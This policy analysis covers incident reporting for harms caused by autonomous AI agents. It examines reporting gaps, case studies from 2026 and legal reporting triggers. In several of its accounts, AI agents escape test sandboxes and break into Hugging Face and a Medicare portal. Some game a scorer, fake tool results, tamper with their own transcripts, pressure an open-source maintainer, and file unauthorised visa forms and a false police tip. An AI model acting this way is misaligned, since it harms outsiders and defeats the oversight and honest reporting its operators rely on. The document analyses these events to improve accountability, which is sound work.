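# Designing incident reporting for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

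## How an AI agent is put together and who can see what it did

Incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of harmful events, and often of near misses, so that people who were not there can act on them. Hospitals and transport regulators have long relied on it. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* for extending it to AI, because many AI risks depend on context and may appear only after release.

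AI agents strengthen that argument and make the work harder. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world over many steps with little human direction. It can send money or delete files directly, whereas a chatbot's text usually causes harm only if somebody acts on it. The parts that produce an agent's actions often belong to different companies, and each company has records of little more than its own part. Here, "incident" means an event in which an agent's actions contributed to actual harm, though laws define the word differently.

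### Parts and parties

An agent is built around a model, the trained network that produces its text, reasoning and decisions. The model alone can only produce output. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffolding, builds its inputs, acts on its outputs, stores its memory and applies checks. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call, such as a browser, a database, a payment service or another agent.

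Faults can occur in any of these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages. The fault is in the scaffolding, so a better model might not fix the bug either.

Real systems are more complicated than these three parts suggest. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. They point out that an agent routinely contains other AI systems, such as sub-agents that take on pieces of the task, models that retrieve documents, and models that judge or block output. An orchestrating agent may choose among them while the task is running, so the combination behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

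Five parties matter for reporting. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts the agent into use, whether or not it built the scaffolding. The tool provider supplies a tool, and the user gives the agent its task and often its access. The affected party suffers the harm and may have no connection to any of the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Apart from the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers, most of the firms behind these agents built on someone else's model, usually GPT, Claude or Gemini.

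### Paying an invoice

Suppose a building firm uses an agent that comes with its accounting software. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from the timber supplier. The firm, as the user, controls the instruction and has already chosen to connect the agent to its inbox and bank account. Both the firm and the accounting-software company, which is the deployer, have a record of the request.

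The scaffolding now assembles an input for the model. It adds the deployer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and perhaps some notes from memory, such as the supplier's bank details from last year. The deployer controls this step and can log all of it, but the bookkeeper normally sees none of it.

The input goes to the developer's servers, where the model produces reasoning and then a request to search the inbox. The developer controls the model and can log its inputs and outputs. OpenAI, for instance, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. The deployer receives the search request but not necessarily the reasoning behind it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software builders, customers can get a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text.

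The scaffolding then passes the search to the email service, which returns the invoice. The email provider controls this step and has the original message and, probably, a log of the access. The scaffolding passes the invoice text to the model, which then outputs a payment request with an amount, an account number and a reference.

Before sending that request on, the scaffolding may ask the bookkeeper to approve it. Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents stop for approval at risky steps such as payments, while Perplexity's Comet carries on once the user has started it. The payment service then makes the transfer and returns a confirmation. The service has the best record of the payment, which shows the time, amount, destination and login. But if the agent used the firm's own login, that record may look the same as if the bookkeeper had paid by hand. Pustozerova and colleagues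 therefore want incident records to show which identity the agent used for each tool call.

An AI agent reports that an invoice is paid. Two weeks later, the supplier calls to ask where the money is, and it turns out the payment went to an account the supplier has never heard of.

Several explanations fit. A fraudster may have sent a forged invoice. The scaffolding may have supplied an old account number from memory, or the model may have changed a digit. The payment service may have matched the wrong payee. Somebody has to compare the original email, the assembled input, the model's output and the request as the payment service received it to tell which of these happened. At least three companies hold those four items between them, and the supplier, who bears the loss, has none of them.

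### What each party can see

The table gives the usual position when each role belongs to a different party.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Inputs to the model and its outputs, including raw reasoning, for as long as it keeps them | Checks in the scaffolding, the final transfer, the unpaid supplier |
| Deployer | The instruction, the assembled input, tool calls and their results | Raw reasoning, how the developer trained the model, what happened inside a tool |
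| Tool provider | The request it received, the login, what it did in response | The user's instruction, the conversation, other tools |
| User | Its own instruction, the access it granted, whatever the agent displays | The assembled input and most of the reasoning |
| Affected party | The harm | Everything before it, often including the fact that an agent was involved |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and 20 of the 30 agents in the index supported it. One of its design principles is that a tool's server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the full history stays with the host, the application that runs the agent. This is sensible security, since a payment service should not be able to read a customer's inbox, but it also leaves the service unable to judge whether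 a payment matched the customer's instruction.

Privacy protections further limit what an AI company can see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company keeps no prompts or responses from eligible customers after processing a request. The same announcement previews a monitoring system that sends OpenAI staff only the category and severity of an alert. The customer may then hold the only copy of the prompts and responses.

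What users can see of an agent's work varies widely between products. A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and actions. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents showed detailed traces with visible reasoning, and another 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. These figures come from public documentation, not testing, so some agents may record more than their makers advertise.

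The affected party is worst placed to see what an agent did. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only 7 published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and 6 identified themselves in a way that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser. Deployers may monitor their own systems closely, but the effects further downstream can be invisible to them, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observes. In the invoice case, for example, the deployer's log ends with a successful payment.

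Better records can fill individual gaps in the evidence. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's specification for payments made by agents, sets out mandates and receipts for both the purchase and the payment, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. This evidence does not itself provide a remedy, and Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, objects that such tracking does not help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. Proof of what the bookkeeper authorised would also not explain how a wrong account number got into the request.

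The other remedy is to collect reports from several parties about the same event. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. A second source was useful even for these collisions, which are much simpler events than an agent's failure.

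### One company in several roles, and no company at all

Sometimes one company runs most of the system. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the scaffolding and runs the virtual computer the agent works on. If such an agent had paid the invoice, OpenAI could in principle reconstruct nearly everything that happened before the payment reached the bank. This makes investigation easier, but it also makes outside scrutiny harder, because the company that holds the evidence has the most to lose from it. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

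Control of an agent can be split between companies, as it is with HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot supplies a platform that runs on OpenAI's models, and its business customers configure their own agents on it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side can fully control or fully see what the other contributes. An incident report form with a single box for "the deployer" would fit this case badly.

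Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network for anyone to download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after such a release the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to monitor or moderate use as a distinctive property of these models. If the building firm ran one on its own office computer, the developer would see nothing, and the assembled input and the reasoning would survive only if the firm's software saved them.

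The email provider and the bank would still have records of their own dealings with the agent. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that reports from those who deal with locally run agents could help fill the gap, though they doubt that such people would know enough about an anonymous agent to support an investigation. But even a report with little detail from a bank is better than none, and a scheme that accepted reports only from developers would miss these incidents altogether.

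### Reporting, disclosing, investigating, blaming

People often use "incident reporting" for four different activities. One is reporting an event, which means telling somebody that it happened. The bookkeeper doesn't need to know the cause to report that, on a particular date, an agent sent a stranger a payment meant for the timber supplier.

A flaw disclosure describes a lasting weakness in a model, scaffolding or tool. For example, the accounting agent might treat text inside an email as though the user had typed it. A researcher could find that flaw in a laboratory and tell the deployer before anyone loses money. Flaws are easily confused with incidents. Ezell and colleagues present EchoLeak as an incident, but they describe a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data, and that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it.

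Investigators start from an event and work back to its contributing factors, the conditions that made the harm more likely or more severe. They need evidence that the person reporting the event seldom has, and obtaining it sometimes requires a body with the authority to ask for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks an investigative safety board could usefully analyse the root causes of significant AI incidents.

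Legal liability is a separate matter, and it may not fall on whoever caused the loss. An agent is not a legal entity, so a court has to decide which person or company is liable under rules about contracts, negligence or consumer protection. For example, a bank might have to refund a payment it handled correctly, and a deployer might owe nothing for a design choice that made the error likely.

A form that combines these will receive fewer reports. If it requires a cause, the bookkeeper cannot complete it, and if it reads like an admission of fault, the deployer's lawyers will not let anyone fill it in.

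### What a scheme is for

A reporting scheme can be used to warn others, learn causes, hold somebody accountable or measure trends. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that reporting can reveal harms regulators did not specify in advance, and that pooled reports can expose weaknesses that several systems share. More than a year later, Pustozerova and colleagues still called the precise goal of incident reporting undefined, with candidates including reproduction of the incident, audit, liability and forensic evidence.

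The choice matters because the aims require different designs. A warning is most useful in the first hours and can go out before the cause is known. Learning takes longer and depends on people being candid about their own mistakes. Accountability requires names, and evidence that will hold up against a party with a strong reason to contest it. Tracking trends requires a reporting form that stays the same for years, even after some of its questions turn out to be poor.

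Privacy makes the conflict worse. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that no single company can be identified. Under such a scheme, the invoice case might be recorded as "payment to wrong recipient", which would be enough to count the incident but not to explain why it happened.

Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. A company is unlikely to volunteer its errors to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. Their review is stronger evidence of what regulators have tended to build than of what works best. European aviation is a partial counterexample because its rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with lenient treatment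 of the reporter and the removal of identifying details. A duty to report can evidently coexist with protection for those who report, but it is much less clear whether it can coexist with punishment.

Three older systems provide evidence on these choices. One is drug safety monitoring, which collects reports of suspected side effects once a medicine is in use. In the United States, the MedWatch system accepts these reports in different formats depending on the kind of reporter. Drug safety monitoring can help show how many harms go unreported, and why.

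The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each catalogued software flaw a unique identifier, so that everyone exposed to the flaw can track and fix it under the same name. The question for agents is how to reach every deployer who shares a flaw in a model, scaffolding or tool.

Hospitals ask staff to report errors and near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but that someone stopped or that by luck did no harm. Hospitals' experience can show whether collecting near misses changes practice or mostly adds entries to a database.

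## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how they came to light

The agent failures of 2025 that people still cite include a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a customer's database, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. The larger cases came in 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left their test or training environments and acted on the systems of outsiders who had not asked for an agent. Several of these outsiders found out only when the developer wrote to them.

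### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

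The agents started leaving messages for one another on an internal software service, and from 8 July they reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name, and took over someone else's application running on the cloud service Modal.

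Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems by an autonomous agent. On 16 July it announced that it had contained the attack and gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it could not say whose agent was responsible, and its first announcement described the model as unknown.

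OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems that at first seemed unrelated to the attack. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

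OpenAI had earlier chances to discover this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same behaviour in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal service. They took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, but the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

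METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

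According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had quickly found a general way to cheat on the test, but they worried that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. An investigator who had only Hugging Face's logs could easily have mistaken the attack for ordinary data theft.

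The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. In more than 7% of them, agents had deliberately faked the result of a tool call. The fakes the investigators saw were simple tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to alter their transcripts afterwards, but the investigators saw no case in which they changed the underlying record.

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problems properly. Nearly all the data came from a single week, although the message boards dated from May and agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. METR's work is good evidence of why the agents acted as they did, but the account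 of the missed alerts still depends on what OpenAI has said.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case began three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and came to light because of it. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, running it on an internal model that was still in training, without the safeguards of the company's public products. A minister released emails and text messages about the case to the Australian parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened next.

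Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. It later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

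OpenAI found the intrusion in a review of past training and test runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The email called the matter a "security vulnerability", although it also described what the model had done on the server. Services Australia's staff treated it much as they would a researcher's tip, and spent the following days checking that the weakness was real. Confusing an incident report with a flaw disclosure caused a practical problem here, because people responding to an intrusion need to find out what the intruder took.

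The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations the next day, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

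In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That explanation is plausible, and any developer will face the same temptation to wait. OpenAI's finding about personal information, which comes from the company's review of its own agent, is the main claim that outsiders still cannot check.

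### Gemini and other intrusions during tests

Much less is known about Google's case. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta do not describe the task, name the victims, or say who noticed the intrusions or when the victims learned of them. Responsibility is harder to assign because an outside laboratory was running the test. A reporting scheme would have to settle whether the laboratory or Google should have warned the companies.

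After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. The review found three intrusions, involving two named Claude models and an internal research model, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*, a news report from July 2026. It is not clear whether anybody could have caught them sooner. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic had not answered that question in its first reply.

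On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that, during a cybersecurity test it was running, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst example, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

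### Visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic disclosed two different cases in October 2026. In one, it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August.

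Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. A department official said the department had processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Since the form was open to the public, there was no break-in for a security team to detect. Anthropic published an account on 9 October but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

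In the other case, a model that Anthropic was testing sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, which they put at about two months. Neither Hoefer nor Curi and colleagues describe the model's task or report whether detectives acted on the tip. A false tip can waste police time or bring suspicion on an innocent person without any computer system failing, so a form that covers only breached systems and stolen data would miss both cases.

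### From event to notification

The table sets out the intervals for the cases with the fullest accounts. Dashes mark what Fischer and Presta do not give.

| Case | Event | Developer identified it | Developer told the affected party | Event to detection | Detection to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | 9 days | Same day |
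| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Gemini | – | – | –; public told after nearly two months | – | – |
| Visa application, first | May | Late September | 8 October | About four months | About two weeks |
| Visa applications, other 19 | August | Late September | 8 October | One to two months | About two weeks |
| Philadelphia tip | July | Late September | Early October | About two months | Two weeks or less |

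In every case with dates, detection took longer than notification. A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an event, so a three-day deadline would have brought the Medicare notice forward by nearly four weeks but would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI knew. To shorten that period, a scheme would have to require developers to look for such events or help the people affected to recognise them.

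The date of discovery is also debatable. The table uses 20 July for Hugging Face because that is when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. But OpenAI's responders had seen agents misusing the internal service on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A report should therefore record both the date of the first alert and the date someone understood it.

Several of these incidents were discovered because the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records. The run of announcements from July onwards therefore partly reflects when companies started looking, and is only weak evidence that agents began to misbehave more often that summer.

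### Who was left to find out

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom. In the Services Australia case, OpenAI knew about the intrusion for weeks while the agency did not. A reporting scheme has to accept reports from victims who cannot identify the agent and from developers who cannot yet say what harm it did, and someone has to match them. In July, the match depended on Hugging Face having gone public and on OpenAI's staff finding the right credentials among many files.

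Contracts would not have helped most of the people affected. The State Department and the Philadelphia police were not using Anthropic's model when it sent them false information, and Services Australia had not signed up for OpenAI's agent. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but the test was unrelated to that relationship. A scheme that warns only a developer's own customers would have reached none of these organizations. Even a directory of emergency contacts might have saved Services Australia a day and a half.

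Public knowledge of these events comes largely from companies that chose to publish. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm (*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). That finding does not settle whether any law covered these particular events. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's AI task force declared that companies must report incidents immediately, but Curi and colleagues note that its statement did not explain how it would enforce this.

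Voluntary accounts can be candid, and OpenAI's included alerts that its own staff had misjudged. But the company decided when to publish, what to leave out and which questions METR could ask. More is known about how the Medicare incident was handled because Senator Fatima Payman requested the government's correspondence. The minister released almost 100 pages, which showed delays by both the Australian government and OpenAI.

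These cases are also a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in everyday use. Most took place during training or testing at a few large developers, often with fewer safeguards than a released product has. The developers also had unusually good records. In late September, Anthropic could still trace a visa application from May, whereas a deployer that kept logs for 30 days would already have lost the records. The known victims include government agencies and a prominent technology company, whose troubles make the news in a way that a timber supplier's missing payment probably would not.

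## Deciding which events must be reported

A reporting scheme needs a trigger, the condition that obliges somebody to file a report. The trigger can be actual harm, a boundary the agent crossed, or harm narrowly avoided. The laws now in force rely mostly on actual harm. OpenAI's agents crossed several boundaries on their way into Hugging Face but did little of the damage these laws list, and lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

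### Harm, boundaries and narrow escapes

Harm is the easiest trigger to recognise. The timber supplier in the invoice example knows that its money has not arrived, even if it has never heard of the agent. Most affected parties could use no other trigger. But a harm trigger misses damage that nobody connects with an agent, and events that did no damage, such as the 20 visa applications that nobody processed. The number of reports also depends on how severe the harm must be. If any financial loss counted, a regulator would receive reports of every mistaken purchase, whereas a threshold of dozens of deaths might produce no reports for years.

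A boundary trigger requires a report when an agent crosses a boundary, meaning a limit that its operator set through instructions, permissions or technical controls. It covers the visa applications and the Medicare break-in without anyone having to prove damage. But it can miss the invoice case. The bookkeeper gave the agent access to the bank account and told it to pay, so the agent stayed within its permissions even though it did harm by using an old account number. Boundary triggers also give deployers a reason to set fewer limits, because a deployer that lets its agent do almost anything will have few crossings to report.

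Outsiders do not know how many reports a boundary trigger would produce. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers, and Anthropic's reply did not address the question. Anthropic found three break-ins in its test records, or about one in 47,000 runs, but that figure counts only the most serious crossings. At OpenAI, the unauthorised message board alone drew about 1,200 agents in a week. A boundary trigger could produce a handful of reports a year or thousands, depending on how serious a crossing must be before it has to be reported.

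A near-miss trigger would cover cases such as a bookkeeper spotting a strange account number and refusing to approve the payment. It can reveal a problem before anyone loses money, but it depends on somebody noticing the event and judging what would otherwise have happened. It is also likely to produce the most reports, since every action a filter blocks might qualify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, so any estimate of the volume would be a guess.

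### Official definitions based on harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has one of the broadest official definitions. It treats an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to:

- people's health
- the running of critical infrastructure
- human rights, or legal protections for fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
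- property, communities or the environment

The definition sets no minimum severity for injury or property damage. The OECD has a separate term, AI hazard, for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both terms exist so that governments and researchers can classify events in the same way, and neither creates a duty to report.

The European Union's AI Act requires reporting, and its definition of a reportable event is narrower. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, such as "serious"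 harm to property.

The European Commission's draft guidance accepts an indirect link between the AI system and the harm, such as an AI output that nudges a person towards a harmful decision, according to Seghir and van den Broek of the consultancy RSM Netherlands. This matters for agents because a human often approves the final step. If the bookkeeper approved a payment to the wrong account, that approval alone would not take the event outside the definition.

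Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document meant to help them comply with the Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting timetable for these models has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Near misses do not trigger a report for these models either, but a developer reporting an incident should include any near-miss data it can reasonably connect to it.

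### Whether the EU required a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models, but it is less clear whether the Act required this. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside Article 3(49), because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

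The Commission's guidelines support the view that OpenAI had to report, because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code's timetable also supports this view. But as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidelines are not binding. Article 3(49) lists the harms that make an incident serious, and a break-in is not among them, so a company could reasonably contest the duty to report.

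The answer may also have depended on whether the agents had taken personal data, because the clause on fundamental rights might then have applied. When OpenAI announced its role in July, it was unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies to these cases at all.

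OpenAI handled a later security incident, known as RubyGems, differently. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. This does not prove that OpenAI was inconsistent, since the two events may have differed in severity. But the law's wording matters in such cases, and Euractiv also found it unclear how serious an event must be to require a report.

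### California's threshold

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
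- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Catastrophic risk here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it.

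Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether that clause covered the Hugging Face attack. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and it was not public in July whether they had tried to hide what they did. The catastrophic-risk condition looked hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

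Arnold and Llerena did not think the exclusion for evaluations applied, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception. But KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text that Sidhu and colleagues quote favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, because the exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behaviour".

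At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair concern, since an office that receives reports of every stolen password will struggle to find the ones that matter. But it does not explain why an attack that an AI system carried out by itself should not be reportable.

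Sixteen days after the hearing, METR published its finding that agents had faked tool results and tried to alter their transcripts. This finding makes the case for deception much stronger, but it does not establish whether catastrophic risk had increased. By then, SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline had passed, even if counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. OpenAI had the transcripts throughout, but California had no report it could use to question the company's interpretation of them.

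OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also include events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. They argue that reporting this wider set of events would add little work for companies, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The narrow definition could then determine who has to provide more detail.

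Requiring developers to report "unexpected" events is better than a threshold that depends on mass casualties, but "unexpected" is a poor test for what must be reported because the developer decides what it expected. A developer that has seen ten escapes could honestly say that it expected the eleventh. A list of observable actions would be harder to dispute. It might include entering an outside system without permission, contacting a real person or agency during a test, using credentials that nobody gave the agent, and disabling a monitor.

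### The US guidance on control incidents

In October 2026 the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) adopted a definition based on boundaries in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean advanced AI. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say it may also apply to deployers.

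An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An incident can occur during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

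The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A single event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent can also break its limits without attacking a computer. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and control of physical equipment. The false tip to the Philadelphia police easily fits the definition of a control incident, although Anthropic's model left the contact field blank and the message was marked as spam, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*.

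The definition's weak point is the word "significant", because the agencies advise companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scoring system to future work. Two developers could therefore classify the same behaviour differently. People can also disagree about implicit limits, but including them is sensible because no operator can write down everything an agent should not do.

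It is less clear which events the White House meant when it told companies in October to report incidents immediately. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes the demand as covering security incidents, while *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes it as covering unauthorised agent behaviour. The visa applications helped prompt the demand, so the White House presumably meant to include them. But a company reading only "security incident" could conclude that filling in a public form was not one.

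### Two cases under each definition

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications. It does not address whether each law covers the company, the model or the place where the event happened.

| Definition | Hugging Face attack | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Probably; the agents broke into private systems and copied private code | Doubtful; the State Department processed none of them and found no compromised system |
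| OECD hazard | Yes, from the time the agents reached the internet | Arguably; false applications could have misled officials |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Disputed | Probably not; no listed harm is known |
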